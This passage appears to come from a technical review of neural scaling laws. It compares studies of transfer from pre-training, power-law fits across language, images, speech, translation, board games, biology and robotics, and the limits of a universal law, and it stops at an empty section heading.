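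Recent results suggest that such choices can have a large effect. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pre-trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and gave them 4 million tokens of a target dataset. In the standard recipe, the learning rate falls to zero at the end of pre-training and restarts for fine-tuning. They replaced this with one continuous schedule that kept the rate high until the last tenth of training. When the target was code, the standard recipe would have needed 9.9 times more target data to match the new one. Mixing some web text back in during the final stage improved data efficiency by a further factor of 1.5. So the value of k depends heavily on how a particular team trained its models in 2020, not just on English and Python.

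The transfer experiments used a tokenizer with a vocabulary designed for English, which encodes the long runs of spaces in Python inefficiently. Chen and colleagues found that adding tokens for those runs to the vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

The law includes the model's size and the amount of Python, but not the amount of English, so a developer could not use the 2021 formula to decide whether to pre-train for twice as long. Barnett (2024) points this out in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, notes that the experiments covered a single pair of datasets, and tests other pairs.

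Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was narrow. They had studied only one target language and one type of network, and they did not know whether other pairs of datasets would give a power law. They also measured only next-token prediction and did not test supervised tasks, where people label the right answers, or reinforcement learning.

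## Whether the transfer law holds for other tasks

Later studies mostly support the transfer law's weaker claim, that pre-training helps larger models more and helps less as data for the target task grows. There is little support for the stronger claim that the formula fitted to English and Python also fits other pairs of datasets. Researchers who tried other pairs often found different formulas, some of which include a minimum error that no amount of pre-training removes.

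### From English to other languages

Christina Kim, then in OpenAI's Scholars programme, ran the closest follow-up in spring 2021. Kim pre-trained six Transformers, with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text. Kim then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish or Chinese, trained matching models from scratch, and calculated the effective data transferred.

For a 16-million-parameter model with 8,000 tokens of the target language, pre-training on English helped most with German, less with Spanish and least with Chinese, though Spanish was only slightly ahead of Chinese. But English kept helping until the model had about 100 million tokens of Spanish, compared with about 10 million of Chinese. In all three languages, pre-training supplied a larger share of the effective data as models grew, and a smaller share as the target-language dataset grew.

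The Python experiments had shown the same pattern. But Kim gave no fitted exponents, so the study provides little evidence about the formula. The ranking of languages is also uncertain. Kim used the same English tokenizer for every language. It splits Chinese into many more tokens than German, so 8,000 tokens of Chinese contain less text. The Chinese text also came from a different kind of source than the Spanish and German. Kim suspected that the results depended heavily on the learning-rate schedule.

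A much larger study of languages appeared four years later. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Most of their transfer experiments mix languages during training instead of using one after another. Their formula keeps the idea of effective data but builds it up differently:

D_eff = D_t + Σ τᵢDᵢ + τ_other · D_other

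D_t is the amount of text in the target language, Dᵢ is the amount in each of three other languages that appear often in the training mix, and D_other is everything else. Each τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token of another language is worth. The full version also gives less weight to repeated text. D_eff replaces the dataset size in an ordinary scaling law. Unlike the 2021 law, this one includes the amount of data from the other languages.

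The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures not used in the fit when each of the three languages had its own exchange rate, compared with 66% when all other languages shared one rate.

Longpre and colleagues also scored how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 targets in their main comparison. Pairs with a shared script did better on average than pairs without one, though both averages were negative, meaning that the languages hurt each other on average. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B had almost no correlation with how much B helps A (−0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi do not. A single distance between two datasets therefore cannot predict transfer, because a distance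 is the same in both directions.

Longpre and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language with training on that language from scratch. With 2 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They had no clear explanation. The result resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models, but at a far larger scale. The compute needed to reach the crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so the number of tokens grows as about N^0.65. A fine-tuned model ten times larger would therefore stay ahead for about 4.5 times as many tokens, which agrees with the 2021 finding that larger models gain more from pre-training.

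### Synthetic images and a floor under the error

Computer-generated images cost little to make, and the program that draws them can also label them, so developers can produce as many labelled images as they like. In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) asked how much training on these images helps with real photographs.

They rendered rooms containing about ten objects each, with random lighting, textures and camera positions. They trained ResNets, an older kind of image network, on 1,000 to 64,000 of these pictures, then fine-tuned them on small samples of real ones. They used four pre-training tasks, such as detecting objects, and three real tasks. For a fixed amount of real data, the error on the real task followed

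error ≈ D · n^−α + C

where n is the number of synthetic images and D, α and C are fitted constants. C is the transfer gap, the error that remains however many synthetic images the network sees. Letting the number of real images, s, vary as well gives

error = δ(γ + n^−α) · s^−β

Here γ limits how far pre-training can reduce the error, and δ sets the overall scale. Since s^−β multiplies the whole bracket, enough real data can still drive the error towards zero.

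Mikami and colleagues fitted this second formula to one pair of tasks, using 2% to 64% of ImageNet as the real data, and got α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8. With these constants, going from 1,000 to 64,000 synthetic images lowers the error by only about 4%, and adding unlimited synthetic images beyond that would lower it by another 0.5%. Doubling the number of real images lowers it by 20%.

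The gap shrank roughly as a power law as the networks grew from 18 to 152 layers. More varied lighting, backgrounds and numbers of objects also reduced it. Adding textures to the objects made it larger, probably because the networks learned to recognise objects by their surfaces instead of their shapes. When rendering more images of the same kind no longer reduces the error, changing the images or the model can therefore still help.

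The individual constants are less certain than the general shape. Each curve had only seven points, and a change in D could offset a change in α, so Mikami and colleagues fixed D at 0.48 for every pair. They later extended two of the curves to 1.28 million synthetic images, and the fit held. They did not test Transformers.

### When better pre-training stops helping

A floor also appeared with real photographs and much larger models. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collected results from more than 4,800 image models at Google, with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Most were Transformers, and others used one of two other designs. Each model had learned to classify pictures from one of two large labelled collections, the bigger of which had 303 million images. The paper compared accuracy on that task with accuracy on more than 20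 downstream tasks, usually after giving the model 1 to 25 examples of each class.

Downstream accuracy rose with pre-training accuracy but then levelled off, usually well below 100%. They fitted

e_D = k · e_U^α + e_IR

where e_U is the error on the pre-training task, e_D is the error on the downstream task, and e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the pre-training error fell to zero. If e_IR came only from ambiguous pictures or wrong labels in the downstream task, it would be the same whatever the model had trained on. It changed with the pre-training dataset and with the number of examples, so it depends on how the two tasks relate.

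Performance levelled off first on tasks such as identifying tissue in microscope images and land use in aerial photographs. For the tissue images, features from the fifth or sixth layer of the network worked better than those from its last layers. The later layers had apparently specialised in distinctions that matter for ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, which is close to the pre-training data, performance kept improving with later layers.

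Henighan and colleagues had found no clear floor in their downstream test, but they used ImageNet, which is a favourable case. A test on tissue samples might have gone differently, though the findings of Abnar and colleagues may not apply to models that learned without labels, as Henighan and colleagues' did, because they studied only training with labels.

Making the model larger, adding pre-training data and training for longer all moved models along the same curve, but changing other training settings moved them off it. For example, a stronger penalty on the weights of the final layer lowered accuracy on the pre-training task but raised it on some downstream tasks, and the best strength differed from task to task. Abnar and colleagues conclude that no single pre-trained model will be best for every task. The curves flattened in the same way when the team fine-tuned whole networks on 1,000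 examples, so the flattening does not come only from leaving most of the network unchanged.

### Reusing a language model for images

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, March 2021) tested how well a model trained only on text transfers to tasks outside language. Lu and colleagues took GPT-2 and froze the parts that do most of its computation. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other small sets of parameters, which together came to 0.086% of the total for one image task. The seven tasks included remembering strings of bits, evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying images, and predicting how proteins fold.

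The frozen model did about as well as Transformers trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a larger version of the frozen model scored 72.1%, against 70.3% for the model trained from scratch. Frozen networks with random weights usually did worse, so the training on text had helped. Lu and colleagues suggested that a language model learns a kind of computation that works on any sequence.

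Four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that the main comparison depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly every task, and it was just below the point where fully trainable models begin to fail. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and picked the best one for each model. They also fixed errors in the list task's code that had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, making those problems impossible to solve.

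| Test accuracy | List operations | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, starting from text model | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

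With a fair choice of learning rate, the frozen language model did worse than a model trained from scratch on all four tasks, which refutes the claim of universal computation. Starting from the language model and then training all of it still gave a gain of nearly 6 points on the pixel-by-pixel task and a very small one on MNIST, with no clear gain on the other two. Rothermel and colleagues could not say which qualities of a task determine whether it benefits. They also found that larger models did better on all four tasks when they started from the text model, but on only one when they started from random weights. That fits the modest version of the transfer law, although neither study measured the benefit in units of data.

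### Barnett's transfer gap

Barnett's 2024 study brought the floor from image models to language models. The formula comes from Mikami and colleagues, with a term added for irreducible loss:

L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on the target data, p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the number of tokens for fine-tuning, and E is the irreducible loss of the target data. As pre-training continues, the pre-training term, A · p^−α, shrinks towards zero, while the transfer gap, G, stays constant. With unlimited pre-training, the loss becomes G · f^−β + E, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce it further.

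Barnett took 15 checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, saved at points up to 300 billion tokens into pre-training, and fine-tuned each on 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted constants.

| Target data | G | β | E | Reducible loss at 1,000 tokens after unlimited pre-training (nats) | Most that pre-training beyond 300 billion tokens could cut from the reducible loss |
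|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 0.55 | 7% |
| Company emails (Enron) | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 0.11 | 2% |
| New mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 0.11 | 20% |

The encyclopedia that GPT-3.5 wrote about an invented world shows how a large G affects a task with little data. Pre-training had already reduced the loss nearly as far as it could, but more than a nat of reducible loss per token was left. Halving the remaining loss at β = 0.123 takes about 280 times more fine-tuning data. Collecting that many more web pages is a nuisance, but collecting that many more recordings of a robot at work may make a project unaffordable. Barnett speculates that in fields such as general-purpose robotics, the gap between cheap data and the target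 task could largely determine how hard the task is to automate, but calls firm conclusions premature. A developer on a fixed budget should spend mostly on pre-training if G is small and mostly on collecting examples if G is large.

It is less clear that G measures how far apart two datasets are. The Enron emails were part of the pre-training data, yet they have a larger G than the mathematics papers, which were not, and about the same G as cat DNA. Barnett attributes the low G for DNA to its high irreducible loss, which leaves little structure to learn. G for mathematics may be zero, since its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.17. On the encyclopedia, a formula without E predicted held-out results just as well, so the constants can barely be estimated separately from these data. These results all come from one model size and fine-tuning sets shorter than two pages of text. Barnett thinks G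 may shrink in larger models, as it did for Mikami and colleagues, but did not test this.

Barnett's formula also conflicts with the 2021 law. To convert it into effective data, find the dataset f₂ that would give the same loss without pre-training:

f₂ = f · [(A + G) / (A · p^−α + G)]^(1/β)

(The version Barnett prints contains an error, but it is also proportional to f.) In Barnett's formula, pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor whether the developer has a hundred tokens or a billion. In the law of Hernandez and colleagues, it adds something closer to a fixed amount. They cannot both be right over the full range. For large datasets, the Hernandez law looks better, because Kim and Longpre and colleagues both saw the advantage of pre-training disappear. For very small ones, Barnett's fit is the more direct evidence. But Barnett's factor itself is useless as an estimate.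 For the encyclopedia it comes to more than 10^16, because the formula has to extrapolate to a model with no pre-training, which Barnett never trained.

### When more pre-training makes things worse

Work by Springer and colleagues on overtrained models shows that the formulas of Mikami and colleagues and of Barnett are too simple. In those formulas, extra pre-training can become useless but never harmful. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 1-billion-parameter model that Springer and colleagues tested with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did only about as well as the version with 1.5 trillion.

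Longer pre-training can harm either performance on the fine-tuning task or the model's earlier abilities, depending on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, while its results on some older language tests fell. They then pre-trained small models of their own, which avoided the public checkpoints' differing learning rates. Even with the best learning rate for each checkpoint, performance on two of the fine-tuning tasks eventually got worse as pre-training went on. On several others, performance did not get worse, but the models lost more of their general ability to predict text.

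A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. A transfer law would therefore need to allow the loss to rise again with more pre-training, and the turning point would depend on the fine-tuning settings and the two datasets. The study did not establish whether the 7-billion-parameter model, which showed no decline, would decline after longer pre-training.

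### Is there a universal law of transfer?

In a 2023 review for Epoch, Villalobos concluded, partly from work by Abnar and colleagues, that no simple universal scaling law covers transfer between arbitrary tasks. Villalobos wrote that pre-training loss predicts downstream performance reasonably well when the tasks are similar, but that architecture and training settings matter a great deal when the tasks are very different.

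The evidence since then mostly supports this. Rothermel and colleagues had already shown that the choice of learning rate could reverse the ranking of methods, and Springer and colleagues found that it could determine whether longer pre-training helps or hurts. Downstream scores are often irregular too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Villalobos's rule is weak because it depends on the word "similar", and a developer cannot reliably judge similarity in advance by looking at the data. Enron emails and cat DNA have nearly the same G, and Chinese and Farsi are not equally useful to each other.

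Recent work has instead measured transfer pair by pair, with some success. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimates how much training on each kind of scan helps with the others, and uses this to divide a training budget among them. At one intermediate budget, this gave a loss of 0.045, compared with 0.080 for a plan that used the same scaling curve for each kind of scan but assumed no transfer between them. The advantage was largest where data was the limiting factor. The method remains untested on larger models. Like the exchange rates of Longpre and colleagues, these estimates are useful within their field but can't be used to predict transfer in another.

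*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) is the most serious attempt at a general account. It proposes that a scaling law stays the same when a reversible transformation turns one dataset into another, and changes predictably when the transformation loses information. The approach recovered data exponents to within 3%, and one application uses laws fitted to ordinary text to predict how models of electronic health records scale. But it transfers the scaling law rather than a trained model, so a hospital could use it to estimate how quickly a model would improve with more records, but not how much pre-training would reduce the number of records needed. It also requires a transformation that approximates the difference between the two domains, and there is no obvious candidate for English and Python.

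Theory has not settled the matter either. In the formulas with a transfer gap, pre-training lowers the whole curve but leaves the fine-tuning exponent β unchanged. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) examines whether transfer can improve the exponent itself in ridge regression, a simple linear method. It notes that several earlier analyses did not establish when transfer gives a strictly better rate than learning from either dataset alone.

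Few studies have tested the specific numbers in the 2021 law. Kim measured effective data but published no exponents, while Mikami, Barnett, Longpre and their colleagues fitted other formulas. None of them checked whether the exponent for model size stays at 0.38 when only the pre-training data changes.

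## Scaling results from other groups and other training methods

The OpenAI papers of 2020 and 2021 had overlapping authors and used much the same models and methods, so a flaw in the approach could have affected all of them. Results from other groups are a better test of whether the power law is general. Baidu and a group centred on MIT published theirs before OpenAI did, and researchers at Google, Amazon and elsewhere followed in 2021. Many of these groups used other kinds of network or training objectives other than next-token prediction.

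### Four kinds of data at Baidu in 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as the training set grows. For each task, they took a leading network of the time, cut the training data into subsets spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. None of the networks was a Transformer. The work used about 50 years of processor time in total.

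| Task | Network | Measure | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Predicting words | LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting words | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.070 |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Classifying images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
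| Classifying images | ResNet | Wrong labels | 0.309 |
| Recognising speech | Deep Speech 2 (LSTM) | Wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Recognising speech | LSTM with attention | Wrong characters | 0.296 |

At these rates, ten times more data halves the error for images and speech but lowers the loss of a word model by only 14%. Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but no real task came near either, except images under one lenient scoring method.

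Changing the network or the training algorithm moved a curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. The two speech networks, for example, are quite different but have almost equal exponents. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the slope probably depends on the problem. It also depends on the measure of error. When they counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488 for the same networks.

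The choice of formula also affects the exponent, as it did in the video studies. Fitting a power law plus a constant to translation models of a fixed size gave exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, while fitting a pure power law to the best model at each data size gave 0.128.

The full curve had three parts. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. With more data, the error followed a power law, and in theory it would eventually level off at a floor, which the team reached only on toy problems. On the largest datasets, the error tended to drift above the power law. Retuning the training settings usually closed much of the gap, so the team advised engineers to treat a departure from the power law as a sign of a training problem. This advice is useful, but it makes the law hard to refute, since a researcher who follows it will keep tuning until the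 results fit the law again.

### A joint formula in 2019

The Baidu team had a law for data but no formula that combined data with model size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied one:

error ≈ a · n^−α + b · m^−β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is a floor on the error. Later studies of mixed data types use the same form. A further correction keeps the predicted error at the level of random guessing when the model or the dataset is tiny.

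They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, varying model size by a factor of at least 4,096 and data by a factor of 32 or 64. The image networks were convolutional, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, and the text networks were LSTMs and one Transformer. For images, the data exponents ran from 0.40 to 1.10 and the size exponents from 0.51 to 1.16. For text, the data exponents ran from 0.74 to 1.01 and the size exponents from 0.22 to 0.56. These exponents look far steeper than OpenAI's, but the two sets cannot be compared directly because the correction for guessing changes what the exponents mean, particularly for text.

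The more convincing evidence is that the formula could forecast the performance of larger networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it to ImageNet networks with at most a sixteenth of the full model size and an eighth of the data, and its predictions for the larger networks were off by 4.5% on average. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average error was 0.5%. Forecasts failed when the small networks did little better than guessing, because their results then gave almost no information about the slope.

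### What was new in October 2020

Several claims that readers often credit to OpenAI were already in print by the end of 2019. These were that error falls as a power law in data for text, images and speech, that the exponent differs between domains but depends little on the details of the network, that the formula needs a floor, and that small runs can predict larger ones. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, describes OpenAI's January 2020 language result as very similar to part of the 2019 work, confirmed at a much larger scale. That is fair for the shape of the curve, but Kaplan and colleagues also added training compute as a variable.

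Besides adding video and mathematics, Henighan and colleagues used one architecture and one loss for every domain. In the Baidu experiments, the image and text models differed in their network, their task and often their measure of error, so any of these could explain why images had a steeper slope. When the network and loss are nearly constant, differences in slope between domains most likely come from the data and its encoding.

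They also found that the best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as roughly C^0.7 in every domain, with fitted exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. Baidu had related the best model size to the amount of data, but its exponent ranged from 0.57 for images to 0.92 for one set of character models. Nobody had reported such a regularity across domains before, though the compute rule later needed correcting.

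The third new result was that ImageNet classification kept improving in models whose loss on pixels had nearly stopped falling. The two earlier papers had measured error only on the task the network was trained for, so neither had tested this.

The two lines of work had people in common. Heewoo Jun was an author of both the Baidu paper and the October 2020 one. Baidu's speech recordings and one of its speech networks came from a project led by Dario Amodei, who was later an author of both of OpenAI's 2020 scaling papers. The experiments were independent, but Jun and Amodei may have brought the idea of looking for power laws with them to OpenAI.

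### Labelled photographs and a bend at both ends

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained Transformers at Google to predict an image's labels rather than generate a sequence. The models took in each whole image as a set of patches. They had 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters and trained on 1 million to 3 billion images. The team measured error on ImageNet, either after fine-tuning or after fitting a linear classifier to ten examples per category.

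The error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute and flattened at both ends. They fitted

E = a(C + d)^−b + c

where c is the error that remains with unlimited compute. The constant d handles the lower end, where even a model with almost no training can guess the most common category.

Their tables of results give a rough estimate of the slope, if compute is the number of images seen times the operations per image. The ten-example error falls with an exponent of about 0.13 among the smallest models, 0.18 in the middle of the range, and 0.07 over the last twentyfold increase in compute. Ten times more compute therefore removes a third of the error in the middle of the range and about 15% at the top.

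This qualifies OpenAI's ImageNet result, which had no clear floor. Henighan and colleagues classified 32×32 thumbnails, and their models were probably too far from the floor for it to be visible.

The error floor is less fixed than the formula suggests. The constants that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to ImageNet imply that a network of unlimited size, trained on unlimited data, would still mislabel about 19% of images. Two years later, the largest Google model mislabeled 9.6%. It had a different architecture and had also trained on 3 billion other images, so the 19% evidently reflected one way of training rather than the difficulty of ImageNet.

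Too little data could also limit performance. Trained on 30 million images, a model with 300 million parameters reached 72.2% accuracy in the ten-example test, but its accuracy fell to 67.2% when training continued for ten times as long. With 3 billion images, the same model improved throughout training and reached 81.5%. The law sometimes fitted imperfectly on one of the smaller tests, which involves identifying breeds of cats and dogs, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledged that it might not be universal.

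### Speech without tokens

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, came closer to OpenAI's training method but did not use its cross-entropy loss. At Amazon, they used up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. Each hundredth of a second of sound becomes 64 numbers, and the model must output the numbers for the latest interval and the nine after it. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and real numbers, so it is not measured in nats and its floor is not an entropy.

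Droppo and Elibol trained both LSTMs and Transformers, the latter with about 0.4 to 65 million parameters. The best loss for a given amount of compute followed a power law plus a constant. The exponent was 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, but both curves levelled off at the same loss, 0.306. Droppo and Elibol took this as a hint that the constant is a property of the data. Henighan and colleagues could not check this because they used only one architecture.

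The results for text are less clear. Two of the datasets in the 2019 study, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, share a test set. The fitted constants imply a loss floor of about 3.9 nats per word for the LSTM trained on WikiText-2 and 3.2 for the Transformer trained on WikiText-103. WikiText-2 also had a much smaller vocabulary, which should have made prediction easier. If the floor depended only on the test text, it would not be higher for WikiText-2.

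The speech scaling laws for model size and data are fitted to very small changes in loss. Their exponents, 0.016 and 0.019, describe the total loss, including the irreducible part. The fitted constants imply that increasing the data from 180 to 11,500 hours of speech lowers the loss only from about 0.335 to 0.317. Many smooth curves would fit a 5% decline, so the compute result is better evidence.

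### Where the plain law failed in translation

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used Transformers and the cross-entropy loss, but split the network into an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They trained models with about 90 million to more than 3 billion parameters at Google, using 2.2 billion English-German sentence pairs.

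A power law in the total number of parameters did not fit, because enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more than enlarging the encoder. A law with a separate exponent for each part did:

L = A · Nₑ^−p · N_d^−q + L∞

Nₑ and N_d are the sizes of the encoder and decoder. On every test set, q was larger than p. If the encoder and decoder grow in proportion, the formula reduces to the ordinary law with an exponent of p + q. The team fitted the formula to models in which only the encoder or only the decoder had grown, and it explained 99.8% of the variation in loss among models in which both had grown.

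The exponents also depended on which language the test sentences were originally written in. When the German text was the original and the English a translation, the baseline model had to grow 11-fold before its reducible loss fell below 0.05 on every test set, but 2.5-fold was enough when the German was the translation, perhaps because translators write plainer text. The slope of the translation curve therefore changed with the test text, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found that changing the test text shifted the curve for language models without altering its slope.

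Lower loss did not always mean better translations. On test sets with translated German, loss kept falling as models grew, but BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, began to drop past a certain model size. A second automatic measure showed the same pattern.

The worst failure came from training on synthetic data. Ghorbani and colleagues had a model translate German web pages into English, then trained new models to translate the English back into the original German. As the new models got larger, loss on the training data kept falling, but loss on real test sentences began to rise at around 400 million parameters, close to the 380 million of the model that had produced the English. They suspected that a model gains nothing useful from being larger than the one that made its data, but did not test this.

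### Board games and a ceiling that is known

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents were trained with AlphaZero, which needs no dataset. A network proposes moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the games it plays against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and the largest training runs used about 10^17 operations, or a thousandth of a PF-day.

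Playing strength rose by about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, for each tenfold increase in compute. At this rate, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that because Elo is logarithmic, a straight line against the logarithm of compute means that the underlying strength follows a power law in compute. It also describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

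The line held between two plateaus. Below a certain amount of compute, agents played at random, and at the top they played perfectly. Jones could confirm this because an existing program plays Hex without error on boards up to 9×9. Perfect play is the highest level the game allows, and the agents reached it, whereas the fitted curves in OpenAI's mathematics experiments stopped short of perfect answers.

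Jones also varied the difficulty of the problem by changing the board size. Each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and curves from small boards predicted the results on larger ones. Playing strength did not jump suddenly as compute or board size changed, though Jones cautioned that this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. Ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search during play. Jones credits Jared Kaplan with suggesting the experiment that showed this, and thanks Kaplan and Danny Hernandez for advice, so this work also had some contact with OpenAI's authors.

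### How the studies compare

| Study | Range | Exponent | Did a plain power law hold? | Shared with OpenAI's 2020 work | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Data, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude | Data: 0.07 to 0.35 | Yes, above a minimum amount of data | Next-token prediction for text | Recurrent and convolutional networks, labelled images and speech |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Size, at least 4,096-fold; data, 32- or 64-fold | Not directly comparable | Only with a floor and a correction for guessing | Next-word prediction, one Transformer | Mostly older networks, labelled images |
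| Zhai and colleagues | 5 million to 2 billion parameters | Compute: about 0.18 in mid-range | Over two orders of magnitude, with a bend at each end | Transformer | Training on labels, error measured after transfer |
| Droppo and Elibol | 0.4 to 65 million parameters | Compute: 0.20 (Transformer), 0.17 (LSTM) | Only with a floor | Transformer, prediction of what comes next | Sound, absolute-error loss, LSTMs as well |
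| Ghorbani and colleagues | 90 million to 3 billion parameters | Varies by test set, larger for the decoder | No, but a law in two sizes did | Transformer, cross-entropy on text | Separate encoder and decoder, translation |
| Jones | Up to 10^17 operations | 500 Elo per tenfold compute | Between two plateaus | Neural networks and a compute frontier | Self-play with search, no dataset |

All six studies in the table found smooth, predictable improvement, although no architecture, loss or type of data was common to all of them. A pure power law was much less robust, as most of the studies needed to add a floor, a correction at the low end or a second size variable. The agreement among the studies does not settle how much forecasters should change their predictions, because all six used tasks where researchers already had networks that worked.

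### Proteins, genomes and robots

In biology, researchers train models on amino acid or DNA sequences much as others train them on text. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that several studies found that the loss closely followed a power law. The link between loss and useful predictions is less certain. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that no comprehensive study had examined how more data affects predictions of protein fitness, meaning how well a protein variant does its job.

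Architecture can matter more for DNA than the early results suggested. In *dnaHNet* (2026), a competing network needed 3.75 times as much compute to match dnaHNet's loss, and the gap widened with scale. The widening gap means that the two networks' scaling curves have different slopes, whereas architectural improvements at Baidu only shifted the curve.

Scaling laws are harder to test in robotics because each example may require a person to operate a machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, describes a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and compute, and improved faster than performance on language tasks. Controlled studies are still rare, and published papers may over-represent successes.

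*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) gives a controlled example. The average score of a robot-control model rose from 0.28 without pre-training to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The distance from a perfect score fits a power law with a correlation of −0.99, but the fit has only four points, and the one without pre-training needed a stand-in value because zero has no logarithm. Between 100,000 and a million demonstrations, the exponent is about 0.10. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after a million demonstrations would take roughly a billion.

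*Physical AI* describes a study in which robots' success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in training, while further demonstrations in familiar environments eventually stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar settings. In another study that the review covers, models with about a billion parameters stopped improving with more pre-training data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

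Most of this work measures whether a robot can cope with new objects and places. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot can do well on that measure and still move too imprecisely for delicate work, because precision depends on the quality of the demonstrations it learned from.

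## Why the same curve appears with different exponents

Henighan and colleagues fitted the formula L∞ + (x₀/x)^α to every kind of data they tried, but the exponent α varied a lot. Since the reducible loss is proportional to x^−α, halving it requires increasing the scale x by a factor of 2^(1/α). The table gives this factor for their fits.

| Domain | Compute exponent | Compute increase that halves the reducible loss | Model-size exponent | Size increase that halves it |
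|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 38-fold | 0.24 | 18-fold |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 59-fold | 0.16 | 76-fold |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | 76-fold | 0.22 | 23-fold |
| Video | 0.14 | 141-fold | 0.24 | 18-fold |
| Images, 32×32 codes | 0.12 | 323-fold | 0.14 | 141-fold |
| Images, 16×16 codes | 0.11 | 545-fold | 0.13 | 207-fold |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,024-fold | 0.13 | 207-fold |
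| Language (total loss) | 0.048 | 1.9 million-fold | 0.070 | 20,000-fold |

These factors are rough because rounding a small exponent changes the factor a lot. An exponent that rounds to 0.10 could mean a 740-fold to a 1,500-fold increase. The ranking also depends on whether the factor measures model size or compute. Video needs the same increase in model size as 8×8 images, but almost four times as large an increase in compute.

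### Why the language figure is not comparable

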